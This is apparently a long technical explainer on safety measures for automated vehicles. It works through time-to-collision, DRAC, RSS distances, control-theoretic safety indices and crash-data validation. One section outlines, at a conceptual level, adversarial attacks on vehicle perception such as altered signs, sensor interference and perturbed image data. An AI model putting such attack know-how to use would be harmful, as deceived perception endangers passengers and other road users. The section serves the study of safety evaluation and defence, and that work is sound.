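# Safety indices for autonomous driving and the risk of attacks on perception

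## What is a safety index, and what is an attack on perception?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task without a human driver. Some of these systems already carry paying passengers. The robotaxi company Waymo has driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Regulators, insurers and developers have to judge whether such vehicles are safe enough, and they would like a number to judge by. A safety index, also called a safety metric or measure, is any rule that turns driving data into a number meant to express safety or danger. Two examples are crashes per million miles and time-to-collision (TTC), the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course.

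Perception is the part of the system that turns sensor data into a list of objects, lanes and signs. A perception attack is a deliberate change to the scene, the sensor signal or the image data that makes perception produce false output. Safety index designers and attack researchers have mostly worked separately, with their own conferences and standards.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a robotaxi is approaching a junction in light rain. There is a stop sign on the right, and a cyclist is crossing from the left.

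Three kinds of sensor record the scene. Cameras capture colour and lettering, so software can read the sign. Lidar sends out infrared laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections, which gives precise distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves. It produces a coarser picture, but measures speed directly and keeps working in rain and fog.

Next, a neural network detects objects in the camera image and returns a list in which each entry has a box around an object, a label such as "cyclist" and a confidence score. Another network does much the same with the lidar points. Fusion then combines the information from the sensors. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of perception attacks, describes two ways to do this. Early fusion merges the raw or lightly processed data before object detection. Late fusion detects objects separately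 for each sensor and then matches the results. For example, a lidar box and a camera box count as one cyclist if they overlap by more than a set threshold.

Tracking links the detections from one instant to the next to estimate the cyclist's path and speed. Prediction extends that path a few seconds ahead. Planning chooses a trajectory for the robotaxi, which in this case is to brake to the stop line and wait. Control converts the trajectory into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes. Meanwhile, localization works out where the vehicle is, often using a detailed map.

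Engineers call this chain the modular pipeline. Each module relies on the previous module's output being correct, so if detection misses a stop sign, planning loses one reason to stop, though it may have others. Waymo also uses its map as an input, which may include permanent signs that the cameras miss but may not include temporary ones at roadworks.

Not every vehicle has these modules. In an end-to-end system, developers train a single model on the whole task, from sensor data to driving. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, as the turning point. In that version, one neural network replaced the entire stack from camera input to steering and braking, along with thousands of lines of hand-written rules. The term is now used more loosely. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu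 and colleagues, 2026) points out that many systems called end-to-end still compute maps, objects and predictions as intermediate steps. They count as end-to-end because developers train those steps to serve the final driving plan.

Waymo's design is somewhere in between. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that training signals flow all the way through, but that also outputs explicit objects and road elements. A separate layer checks each planned trajectory before the vehicle follows it. An index of perception accuracy compares a system's list of objects with the truth. If a system produces no such list, the index can't be calculated, and only the driving can be measured.

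### From driving data to a number

A safety index is a function *f* that maps a driving record *D* to a number *f(D)*. The record might contain crash reports, positions and speeds, or object lists. Two indices can give different results for the same vehicle because they use different records, so it helps to classify indices by the type of record they use.

Some indices count past crashes, injuries or deaths and divide by exposure, usually miles driven. The denominator causes problems. RAND's *The New AV Challenge* (2018) criticized companies for reporting how far their test vehicles had driven without disclosing the weather, traffic or time of day.

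Other indices are based on vehicle motion, such as time-to-collision, counts of hard braking, and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving at it. Researchers call these surrogate safety measures because they are used in place of crash counts.

A third family scores perception output. The usual one is average precision (AP), which combines missed and false detections into a single accuracy figure. Some authors have tried to bring danger into the score. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes

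*S = w<sub>D</sub>S<sub>D</sub> + w<sub>T</sub>S<sub>T</sub>*

where the two part-scores take account of whether an object matters for a collision and how long perception needed to detect it, and the weights add up to 1. The result lies between 0 and 1 and falls into one of five classes. The user picks the weights, and they can decide the verdict. Suppose *S<sub>D</sub>* is 0.1 and *S<sub>T</sub>* is 0.4. With a weight of 0.8 on the first part the total is 0.16, which the scheme classes as "insufficient, high risk of fatality". With equal weights it is 0.25, one class better, and perception has not changed at all.

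Simulator scores are the last type of index. The better ones come from closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle's actions change what it senses next. In an open-loop test, the software processes a recording, so its decisions don't affect the traffic. A typical closed-loop score, used in *AutoAgent0* (2026), multiplies the share of the task the vehicle completed, between 0 and 1, by a penalty factor for each recorded infraction. A vehicle that completes its task but incurs penalty factors of 0.7 and 0.5 scores 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

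Researchers study some of these families more than others. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) reviewed studies that compare simulated with real tests. It found 107 that compared sensor data or perception and 96 that compared driving behaviour, but only 34 that looked at safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Another 23 reported no metric.

Behind most of these numbers stands the idea of risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the definitions through the industry's standards. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm, and safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. It counts only harm to people; UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, adds damage to property, animals and the environment. The simplest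 way to combine the two quantities is to multiply them and add up over everything that can go wrong:

*risk = Σ (probability of event × severity of event)*

If risk is probability multiplied by severity, a scrape that happens once in a million miles carries the same risk as a crash a hundred times worse that happens once in a hundred million miles. Few indices estimate both factors. A plain crash count ignores severity, and time-to-collision is related to the chance of a collision but doesn't measure how badly anyone would be hurt.

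### Leading and lagging measures

In 2017 Uber's self-driving unit asked RAND, an American research organisation, for a way to discuss the safety of automated vehicles that would work across companies. The resulting report, *Measuring Automated Vehicle Safety* (Fraade-Blanar, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018), borrowed the distinction between lagging and leading measures from occupational safety. Lagging measures record harm, such as crashes, injuries, deaths and repair bills, while leading measures record behaviour that tends to come before harm.

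Leading measures are attractive because the events they count are common. A fleet may need to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate is informative, while traffic violations accumulate quickly. But a leading measure is useful only to the extent that it predicts harm, and for automated vehicles much of the evidence for that link comes from human drivers. People with more infractions go on to have more crashes, and failing to yield and disobeying signals are the strongest predictors. Fraade-Blanar and her co-authors assumed that something similar could hold for software, but stated that it might not.

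They discussed two other leading measures at length, disengagements and "roadmanship". A disengagement occurs when the automated mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. Data existed because California required companies to report disengagements, but the count depends on how cautious the driver is, and a company that wants a low figure has a reason to discourage its drivers from intervening. Roadmanship, their own term, means driving without creating hazards and responding well to the hazards others create. They listed time-to-collision as one way to measure it.

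They also set four demands on any measure. It should be valid, meaning that it tracks safety; reliable, meaning that it is consistent and objective; feasible to collect at reasonable cost; and "non-manipulatable", or hard to tamper with or game. They then gave example metrics possible ratings:

| Example metric | Valid | Reliable | Feasible | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per mile on public roads | High | High | Medium | High |
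| Crashes of a set severity per hour of driving | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Intrusions into a safety boundary around the vehicle, per customer | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| Safety-related infractions counted by the vehicle, per city block | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Disengagements per scenario on a closed course | Low | Medium | High | Low |
| Serious injuries per simulated mile | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

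No row scores high in every column, and the authors recommended combining metrics to offset each other's weaknesses. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Outcome reporting*, a British transport research report, likewise rejects any single measure based on traffic statistics and recommends using both leading and lagging indicators.

The fourth demand addresses the RAND team's worry that developers would make their own figures look better, for instance by building a vehicle to pass a known test. It doesn't cover attacks by outsiders. Deaths per mile rates "high" because a company can hardly hide a death, but that rating doesn't reflect what would happen if an outsider tampered with the road signs. If nobody attacked the fleet while it drove its miles, the death rate contains no information about attacks.

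Fraade-Blanar and colleagues called cybersecurity critical to safety but left it for separate treatment because it involves adversaries who deliberately look for weaknesses. They also noted that defaced road signs could fool an automated vehicle without confusing a human driver. They wrote that vehicles must withstand such interference, but none of their leading or lagging measures tests for it.

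### Kinds of perception attack

Attacks come in three broad kinds:

- **Altered objects or signs.** Someone changes the scene itself, for example with a sticker on a sign or a pattern on the road surface, and perception misinterprets what the sensors correctly record.
- **Interference with sensors.** Someone directs light, sound or radio waves at a sensor so that the measurement is already false.
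- **Altered image data.** Someone makes slight changes to the data that go into a neural network, often too small for a person to notice, and the network predicts wrongly, as Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, define it.

*Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calls attacks through the scene "indirect" and attacks on the sensor "direct", while Khan and colleagues write of physical-world and sensor attack surfaces. To change image data, an attacker needs access to the data after the camera has recorded them, which is easy in a laboratory and much harder in traffic.

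An attack at the junction could cause perception to misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign or leave the cyclist off the object list. It could also cause perception to add a phantom, an object that isn't there, and the robotaxi would brake unnecessarily. If perception misplaced the lane markings, the vehicle could drift.

How worrying these attacks are depends on the threat model, which describes what an attacker knows, can access and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the software. A black-box attacker sees at most its inputs and outputs. Khan and colleagues found that black-box attacks mostly targeted cameras, while most work on lidar and radar assumed white-box knowledge. Most of the studies tested their attacks on recorded data or in simulation, and only some tested them physically.

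The results are hard to compare because papers define success differently. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reached its goal. Curran and colleagues observe that some papers count a wrong label as success, while others require the attack to evade a popular defence. Few establish whether the vehicle would do anything dangerous. Missing a sign in most video frames is a component-level result, an effect on one module, whereas crossing a stop line is a system-level result. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, analysed 121 papers on sensor attacks and stress that component-level success does not guarantee system-level harm, since fusion and tracking may compensate for the error. Their analysis assumes a modular pipeline and excludes end-to-end systems.

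### Faults, weather and dangerous traffic

A robotaxi can miss a stop sign without being attacked. If a camera cable has worked loose, that is a fault, which ISO 26262 covers. If low sun or heavy rain defeats a working camera, the failure comes from a limit of the system's design. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers this case, and its term for the sun or rain is a triggering condition. In an attack, someone causes the error on purpose and can choose when and where it happens. The three may be impossible to tell apart from the vehicle's logs alone. Zhang and colleagues, for example, allow for attacks whose errors look just like benign faults.

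Adversarial traffic consists of simulated road users that testers make behave dangerously. Waymo's example is a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway, and Nebot and Berrio Perez describe developers generating abrupt cut-ins to train their models on rare events. This differs from an attack on perception because no sensor is deceived. The perception system can detect the car correctly, and the difficulty is deciding how to respond. A vehicle could therefore pass thousands of these tests and still fail to stop at a doctored stop sign.

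If someone alters a stop sign and a robotaxi crosses the stop line without slowing, but the cyclist has already cleared the junction, the crash rate does not change. The infraction count should rise. But RAND preferred infractions recorded by the vehicle to those recorded by police, and a vehicle that relies on its own object list won't record this one because the list contains no stop sign. Perception accuracy drops only if the test images include altered signs, and a simulator score drops only if the simulation includes them. So, in addition to RAND's four requirements, we should ask whether a safety index would change if someone deceived the vehicle.

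## How is danger computed from positions and speeds?

If a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), 40 m behind another car doing 10 m/s in the same lane, most drivers would feel that something has to change soon, even though the crash count would be zero. Motion-based measures quantify this danger using the gap between the cars, their speeds, and sometimes their accelerations and dimensions.

Most of these measures are older than automated driving. General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts as well as accidents in 1968, and researchers worked out how to measure conflicts in the 1970s. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) describes this history and collects more than three dozen measures. It calls them criticality metrics, where criticality is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. The positions and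 speeds can come from a simulator, a roadside sensor or the vehicle's own perception. The formula is the same in each case, and the accuracy of its result is limited by the accuracy of those inputs.

### Time-to-collision

Time-to-collision divides the gap by the closing speed:

*TTC = d / (v<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>)*

Here *d* is the gap in metres between the two bumpers, and *v<sub>r</sub>* and *v<sub>f</sub>* are the speeds of the rear and front cars in metres per second. The example gives 40 / (20 − 10) = 4 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front car, the gap never closes and TTC is infinite.

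The formula assumes that both cars keep their present speed and course, but an attentive driver would brake well before the 4 seconds ran out. The figure is better read as the time available to avoid a collision than as a forecast of one. Braking takes up part of that time. *AuthSim* (2025), a method for generating dangerous test scenarios, uses a variant called time-to-brake, which subtracts that part. If the rear car can brake at 8 m/s², it has about 3.4 seconds left before it must start braking.

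Westhofen and colleagues define TTC more generally as the time until the distance between the two road users, as predicted by a motion model, reaches zero. A model that holds both speeds constant gives the simple formula. Other models give different TTC values for the same scene.

### Braking cars and crossing paths

Modified time-to-collision (MTTC) lets both cars keep their present acceleration instead of their present speed. Let Δ*v* be the closing speed, and Δ*a* the rear car's acceleration minus the front car's, with braking counted as negative. The cars meet when Δ*v*·*t* + ½Δ*a*·*t*² = *d*, which gives

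*MTTC = (−Δv + √(Δv² + 2Δa·d)) / Δa*

If the front car brakes at 2 m/s² and the rear car holds its speed, Δ*a* is 2 and the formula gives 3.1 seconds instead of 4. The formula can be inaccurate when the front car brakes hard, because it treats the car as reversing after it stops. At 8 m/s², the front car stops after 1.25 seconds, and the formula gives 2.2 seconds. If the car stays where it stops, the answer is 2.3 seconds.

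Both formulas treat the road as a line. At a junction the paths cross, and a model that treats road users as points almost never predicts a collision, because two points rarely reach the same spot at the same time. Westhofen and colleagues note that TTC is then infinite in many scenes. If the robotaxi's bumper is 20 m from the crossing point at 10 m/s and the cyclist's front wheel is 8 m from it at 5 m/s, the cyclist gets there after 1.6 seconds and the robotaxi after 2.0, so the point model predicts no collision. But a bicycle is about 1.8 m long and a car is about as wide, so the back wheel clears the car's path only after 2.1 seconds, and the robotaxi hits it.

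Two-dimensional TTC deals with this by predicting the area each road user will cover and finding when those areas first overlap. In the example, it gives about 2 seconds. It still assumes that both road users will keep moving as they are now, and it requires their headings and dimensions as well as their speeds. The difference between one- and two-dimensional TTC also matters outside junctions. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which one-dimensional values were off by roughly 20 per cent, even for critical cases below 1.5 seconds.

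Worst-case TTC is more cautious. It considers every movement physically open to both road users, rather than a single prediction, and returns the time to the earliest possible collision. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies a similar idea, with limits on how hard each side can accelerate. In one encounter, the ordinary TTC ranged between 3 and 7 seconds, while the cautious version fell to about 2.7. This caution causes false alarms, since almost any two cars in neighbouring lanes *could* collide within a few seconds.

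### Post-encroachment time

Post-encroachment time (PET) needs no prediction, only two recorded times for the area where the paths cross:

*PET = t<sub>enter</sub>(second) − t<sub>exit</sub>(first)*

If the robotaxi slows a little and enters the area at 3.1 seconds, one second after the bicycle has left it, PET is 1 second. Calculating PET requires no assumptions about what either of them will do, because it uses what both have already done. This makes it robust, and Salah and colleagues describe it as fairly insensitive to errors in the recorded paths, but it also means that PET cannot warn of the event it measures.

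PET also ignores speed, so a car that passes one second behind a cyclist scores the same at 3 m/s as at 20 m/s. If the robotaxi stops and waits, there is no second entry, so PET is undefined. Predictive versions estimate the two arrival times in advance, usually under the constant-speed assumption that PET avoids.

### How hard the follower must brake

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) expresses danger as effort rather than time. For a car following another in the same lane,

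*DRAC = (v<sub>r</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>)² / 2d*

in metres per second squared. The example gives 10² / 80 = 1.25 m/s², which is gentle braking. The MTTC formula agrees: if the rear car brakes at exactly 1.25 m/s², the expression under the square root is zero, and with any harder braking there is no solution and no collision.

DRAC squares the closing speed, so it can differ between scenes with the same TTC. A car closing at 20 m/s from 80 m also has a TTC of 4 seconds, but it must brake at 2.5 m/s², twice as hard as in the earlier example. Westhofen and colleagues also list the brake threat number, which divides the required braking by the braking the car has available. If the car can brake at 8 m/s², the earlier example has a brake threat number of 0.16. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the crash.

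DRAC in this form assumes that the front car keeps its speed and that the rear car starts braking at once. Both assumptions lower the result. If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 6.25 m, and the rear car has 46.25 m to stop from 20 m/s, which requires a deceleration of 4.3 m/s². If the rear driver also needs one second to react, 26.25 m are left for braking and the required deceleration rises to 7.6 m/s², close to the limit of the brakes.

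### The RSS following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, started from that worst case. They worked at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted a rule that developers could prove a car obeys. No car can rule out every collision, because one that is boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the cars around it steer into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), therefore requires only that a car never *cause* a crash, as long as others stay within stated limits. It states five common-sense rules mathematically, the first of which is not to hit anyone from behind.

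The minimum safe gap behind another car is

*d<sub>min</sub> = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½a<sub>accel</sub>ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρa<sub>accel</sub>)² / 2b<sub>min</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>max</sub>*

or zero if the result is negative. Here *ρ* is the rear car's response time, *a<sub>accel</sub>* the most it might accelerate during that time, *b<sub>min</sub>* the braking it will at least apply afterwards, and *b<sub>max</sub>* the hardest braking it expects of the front car. Take a response time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and front-car braking of 8 m/s²:

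- While responding, the rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 m and speeds up to 22 m/s.
- Braking from 22 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 60.5 m.
- The front car travels 6.25 m before it stops, which the formula subtracts.

The required gap is 75.25 m, and the actual gap is 40 m.

The formula compares only the stopping points, which is enough because the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. The rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so after their speeds are equal, the gap can only shrink until both stand still. RSS calls a situation dangerous as soon as the gap falls below the minimum. During its response time, the rear car may then do anything up to the acceleration limit, but afterwards it must brake at *b<sub>min</sub>* or harder until the danger has passed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car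 in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the result for motion along a lane using KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems.

RSS sets a minimum distance along the lane and another sideways, and two cars are in danger only if they are closer than both minimums. For oncoming cars, it assumes that both will brake, so the required gap includes both stopping distances. The car on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder than the other.

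The proof holds only if the front car does not reverse or brake harder than *b<sub>max</sub>*. Raising *b<sub>max</sub>* makes the proof cover more cases but requires larger gaps between cars. With an infinite value, every car ahead counts as stationary, and the required gap in the example is 81.5 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the values. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, also notes that the positions and speeds in the condition come from perception and may be wrong.

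### Two indices, one scene

A TTC of 4 seconds is well above the 1.5 seconds that Salah and colleagues give as a common threshold, and braking at 1.25 m/s² would barely disturb a passenger. But the same scene is dangerous under RSS, because the gap is 35 m shorter than RSS requires. The results differ because TTC and DRAC assume that the front car keeps its current speed, while RSS assumes that it brakes as hard as it can.

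If it does, a rear car that speeds up for a second and then brakes at only 4 m/s² hits the stationary car at about 17 m/s. But a rear car that holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 8 m/s² stops with 1.25 m to spare. So a violation of RSS means that the mild response the rule prescribes would no longer be enough to prevent a crash if the front car made an emergency stop. Such a crash may still be unlikely, and harder braking may still prevent it.

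The verdict also depends on the parameters. Hasuo cites values with the same acceleration and braking but a response time of 0.3 seconds, which reduce the required gap to 53 m. If the rear car also commits to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap falls to 35 m, and the scene is safe.

If both cars instead drive at 20 m/s, 5 m apart, the closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite and DRAC is zero, the safest values either can take. But if the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by 4 m in the first second. A rear driver who needs that second to react has 1 m left and is closing at 8 m/s, so braking can't prevent a collision. RSS requires a gap of 56.5 m here. Time headway, the gap divided by the rear car's speed, is only 0.25 seconds, which also shows the danger. Mobileye's *RSS explained: the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety* presents the RSS distance as a formal version of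 the "2 to 3 seconds" that learner drivers are told to leave.

| Measure | 40 m gap, 20 m/s behind 10 m/s | 5 m gap, both at 20 m/s | Assumption about the car in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 4 s | Infinite | Keeps its speed |
| MTTC, front car braking at 2 m/s² | 3.1 s | 2.2 s | Keeps its acceleration |
| DRAC | 1.25 m/s² | 0 | Keeps its speed |
| Time headway | 2 s | 0.25 s | None, only its present position counts |
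| Gap minus RSS distance | −35 m | −51.5 m | May brake at up to 8 m/s² |

The 40 m scene is more dangerous than the 5 m scene according to TTC and DRAC, but less dangerous according to the other three measures. The choice of measure can therefore change which of two vehicles is rated safer.

### Which measure fits which conflict

Salah and colleagues reviewed 56 sources on roadside sensing, near-miss measures and vehicle control, and concluded that "No single SSM [surrogate safety measure] is universally valid". They match measures to types of conflict. Ordinary TTC suits rear-end conflicts on straight roads, and MTTC suits stop-and-go traffic. Two-dimensional TTC extends to crossing, turning and lane changes. PET suits crossings and conflicts involving pedestrians and cyclists, but it can only be calculated after the event. The review is narrative and does not formally grade the evidence,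 so the matching rests largely on the logic of the formulas and on how earlier studies used them.

Westhofen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion. They found that TTC with constant speeds suits car-following but is much less sensitive at junctions and in other motorway situations, and they advised against relying on it alone in cities. They propose that an engineer list what the application needs and then pick measures with matching properties. For example, someone searching a large archive for dangerous scenes can tolerate false alarms but wants few misses, while a planner that brakes whenever a measure crosses its limit needs few misses and few false alarms. They based these requirements on their own expertise and call them hypotheses. Their review leaves out measures of perception and treats each road user as a black box.

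*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested several measures on simulated crash scenarios with about 5.5 million labelled objects. For pedestrians, TTC had a precision of 0.99, so nearly everyone it flagged was critical, but its recall was 0.03, so it missed 97 per cent of the critical pedestrians. RSS had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.28. Time-to-accident, which measures the time from an evasive manoeuvre to the collision, caught 97 per cent of the critical pedestrians but gave about ten false alarms for each correct one. The paper's own measure, which allows for a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, had a precision of 0.96 but still missed more than half of the critical pedestrians.

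The exact figures depend on what counts as critical, and there is no agreed standard. The team based one set of labels on agreement among existing measures, including TTC and RSS, and another on the areas each road user could reach. A generous definition of reach lowers the recall of any measure that assumes pedestrians walk in a straight line. The team also trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, which scored above 0.9 on both precision and recall across all types of road user. But they set the decision thresholds of their trained models on the test data, which inflates the scores. These details cannot fully explain the gap between 0.03 and 0.97 for two established measures.

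### From moments to a score

A formula gives a value for one pair of road users at one instant. A drive contains thousands of instants and many road users, so producing a single score requires choosing a threshold and a way to combine the values.

*AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated driving scenarios, uses the lowest TTC in each episode. It classifies an episode as unsafe if that value is below 0.5 seconds, and sets the limit for a near miss at 1.0 second. Salah and colleagues report that 1.5 seconds is a common limit, and cite a study that derived a limit of 1.15 seconds by clustering TTC values observed at junctions. An encounter with a minimum TTC of 1.3 seconds is therefore a near miss under the 1.5-second limit but not under the others. Salah and colleagues also cite a PET threshold as high as 6 seconds.

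The lowest value isn't the only way to summarise an encounter. Time-exposed TTC (TET) adds up how long TTC stays below a threshold *τ*, and time-integrated TTC (TIT) also counts how far below it falls:

*TIT = ∫ (τ − TTC(t)) dt, taken over the time when TTC is below τ*

If the rear car in the first example holds its speed for two seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² until it matches the front car's speed, its lowest TTC is 1.9 seconds. With a threshold of 3 seconds, its TET is 2.8 seconds and its TIT is 2.1 s². *AgentDrive*'s rule would label the episode safe. When the speeds match, the cars are 7.5 m apart and TTC is infinite, although RSS still requires a gap of almost 23 m. Westhofen and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet say which way of combining values over time is best, and that the choice depends on the measure and its use. The same problem arises when combining values across several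 road users, where an average can hide the one that poses the danger.

Some researchers build a graded score instead of a pass or fail. Hasuo describes the simplest version for RSS, which takes the margin itself as the score, −35 m in the example. Candela, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Quantitative Risk Indices for Autonomous Vehicle Training Systems*, scale the margin to a risk index between 0 and 1. The index is 0 if the gap meets the RSS distance, and 1 if it is too short even for a car braking as hard as it can. In between it changes linearly. If the rear car's brakes can deliver 8 m/s², the lower limit in the example is 45 m, so a gap of 40 m scores 1 and a gap of 60 m scores 0.5. They compute a sideways index in the same way and multiply the two:

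*r = (r<sub>lon</sub>)<sup>β</sup> × (r<sub>lat</sub>)<sup>γ</sup>*

The exponents *β* and *γ* reflect how much risk the user will accept. Setting *β* = 2 lowers the score for the 60 m gap from 0.5 to 0.25, even though the cars have not moved. The paper presents *r* as the likelihood of a collision, but calculates it without crash data. It describes planned simulations to test *r* by randomly disturbing the vehicles' behaviour and their estimated positions and speeds.

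Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety-Aware Computing System Design in Autonomous Vehicles*, used RSS to assess a vehicle's computing system rather than its driving. They ran vehicles of the robotaxi developer Pony.ai for more than 200 hours and 2,000 miles and found that perception took up 74 per cent of the system's response time. In several emergencies, a delay in processing lidar data led to hard braking. They argued that average or maximum delay is a poor measure of safety because the same delay is more dangerous at high speed or in a short gap. In the worked example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 3 m to the RSS distance.

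*A safety score for the assessment of driving style* (2021) scores ordinary motorway driving without needing any collisions. It takes the usual ranges of following distance, time headway and TTC for each manoeuvre from an existing data set of motorway traffic. It then matches values within those ranges to "safety indexes" and combines the indexes into one score for the whole drive. The method treats safety as declining gradually as margins shrink, rather than ending at a threshold, and treats the normal margin as dependent on the traffic.

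In a simulator test, one person drove normally and another drove riskily, and the score distinguished between them. This was an easy test, since the risky driver was told to produce exactly what the score measures, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. The paper accepts that good drivers and automated vehicles will sometimes score badly, and would reject a driving style only if the index is low for a significant part of the drive. This is sensible for judging habits, but a four-second lapse is about 0.2 per cent of a half-hour drive, so a measure of persistent bad habits will hardly register it, whatever its cause.

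A broader score would also need other kinds of measures. In *Driving Safety Performance Assessment Metrics for ADS-Equipped Vehicles*, Wishart, Como and colleagues (2020) compiled a list of measures covering near misses, driving behaviour and traffic violations, which they planned to combine into one overall score. They were also fitting a junction with cameras, lidar and radar, because some of the measures require data from outside the vehicle.

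### The safety index of control theory

Control engineers use "safety index" to mean a function of the vehicle's state, written *φ*, that the controller must keep at or below zero during the drive. High values of *φ* mean danger, whereas in the driving-style score, which is calculated after the drive, low values do.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Index Synthesis via Sum-of-Squares Programming*, set out how it works. The user first chooses a basic function *φ*<sub>0</sub> that is at or below zero in every acceptable state. If the rear car must stay at least 5 m behind the front car, *φ*<sub>0</sub> = 5 − *d*, which is −35 in the example. On its own this reacts too late, because a car that is 5 m away and still closing at 10 m/s can't stop in time. So the full index adds the rate at which *φ*<sub>0</sub> is changing, and higher derivatives if necessary:

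*φ = φ<sub>0</sub> + k<sub>1</sub>φ<sub>0</sub>′ + … + k<sub>n</sub>φ<sub>0</sub><sup>(n)</sup>*

For the two cars, this becomes *φ* = 5 − *d* + *k*·Δ*v*, where *k* is a time in seconds that the designer picks. In the example, *k* = 2 gives *φ* = 5 − 40 + 20 = −15.

While *φ* is below zero, the controller carries out the planned action. When *φ* reaches zero, the controller looks for the action closest to the planned one that stops *φ* from rising. If it can always find one, a car that starts in the safe region never leaves it, a property called forward invariance.

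The guarantee can fail because brakes have limits. With *k* = 2 and a closing speed of 10 m/s, *φ* reaches zero at a gap of 25 m. To keep *φ* from rising while the front car holds its speed, the rear car must brake at Δ*v*/*k* = 5 m/s². If it can brake at only 4 m/s², no permitted action satisfies the condition, even though braking at that rate would avoid this particular collision. With *k* = 3, the controller intervenes at 35 m and the required braking is only 3.3 m/s², but a closing speed of 15 m/s would again require 5 m/s². Zhao and colleagues developed a method for finding values of *k* for which a permitted action exists at every point on the boundary. Because there are infinitely many such points, the method converts the problem into one that standard software can solve. They tested it on robot arms and ground vehicles.

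The two meanings are closely related, because without the 5 m margin the condition *φ* ≤ 0 becomes *d*/Δ*v* ≥ *k*, which requires TTC to be at least *k* seconds. The control engineer also proves that the vehicle can always obey this rule. Salah and colleagues caution that putting a near-miss measure into a controller doesn't make it a valid safety constraint. The designer has to account for how the vehicle moves and what its brakes can do, and the vehicle must start in a safe state. The guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of the vehicle's state, so it no longer holds if the perceived gap is wrong.

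## Do near-miss measures predict crashes?

None of these formulas uses crash records, so researchers need data to check whether small margins go with more crashes. They call this check validation.

### What a valid measure has to do

*From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026) takes two tests from earlier research on distracted drivers. The first is whether near misses have similar causes to crashes, and the second is whether the frequencies of the two are strongly correlated. Most studies check only the correlation, because comparing causes requires detailed crash investigations.

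A correlation between near misses and crashes can mislead if the two have different causes. Suppose drivers often brake hard for a traffic light just past a bend, and tired drivers crash at night by running off the bend. Roads like this would have many hard-braking events and many crashes, but moving the light would reduce only the hard braking.

The relation between a near-miss measure and crashes also has to hold for the roads and drivers the measure will be used to assess, not just for those researchers studied.

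### Hard braking and road segments

Li and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, compared police-reported crashes with hard-braking events. *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (Arora and Li, 2026) gives the threshold as a deceleration of 3 m/s². The team interprets braking this hard as an evasive manoeuvre. The braking data came from cars using Android Auto, Google's in-car phone system, for navigation. The study used ten years of crash records, with 1.3 million crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 428,000 crashes on 65,500 segments in Virginia.

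The team used a negative binomial model, which suits counts that vary more than pure chance would make them. The expected number of crashes on a segment is

*V × L × m × exp(β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>p</sub>x<sub>p</sub>)*

where *V* is the traffic volume, *L* the length of the segment and *m* the number of years. These three factors stop a road from looking dangerous merely because it is long or busy. The *x* values describe the segment: its rate of hard braking, road type, number of lanes, bends, and whether it has a ramp.

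The coefficient for hard braking was 0.23 (standard error 0.02) in Virginia and 0.02 (standard error 0.007) in California. Both are statistically significant, but Virginia's is more than ten times California's. The results table labels the predictor as the logarithm of the braking rate. If that is the natural logarithm, doubling the rate of hard braking is associated with 17 per cent more crashes per mile in Virginia and 1.4 per cent more in California. A ramp is associated with 68 per cent more crashes in Virginia and about three and a half times as many in California.

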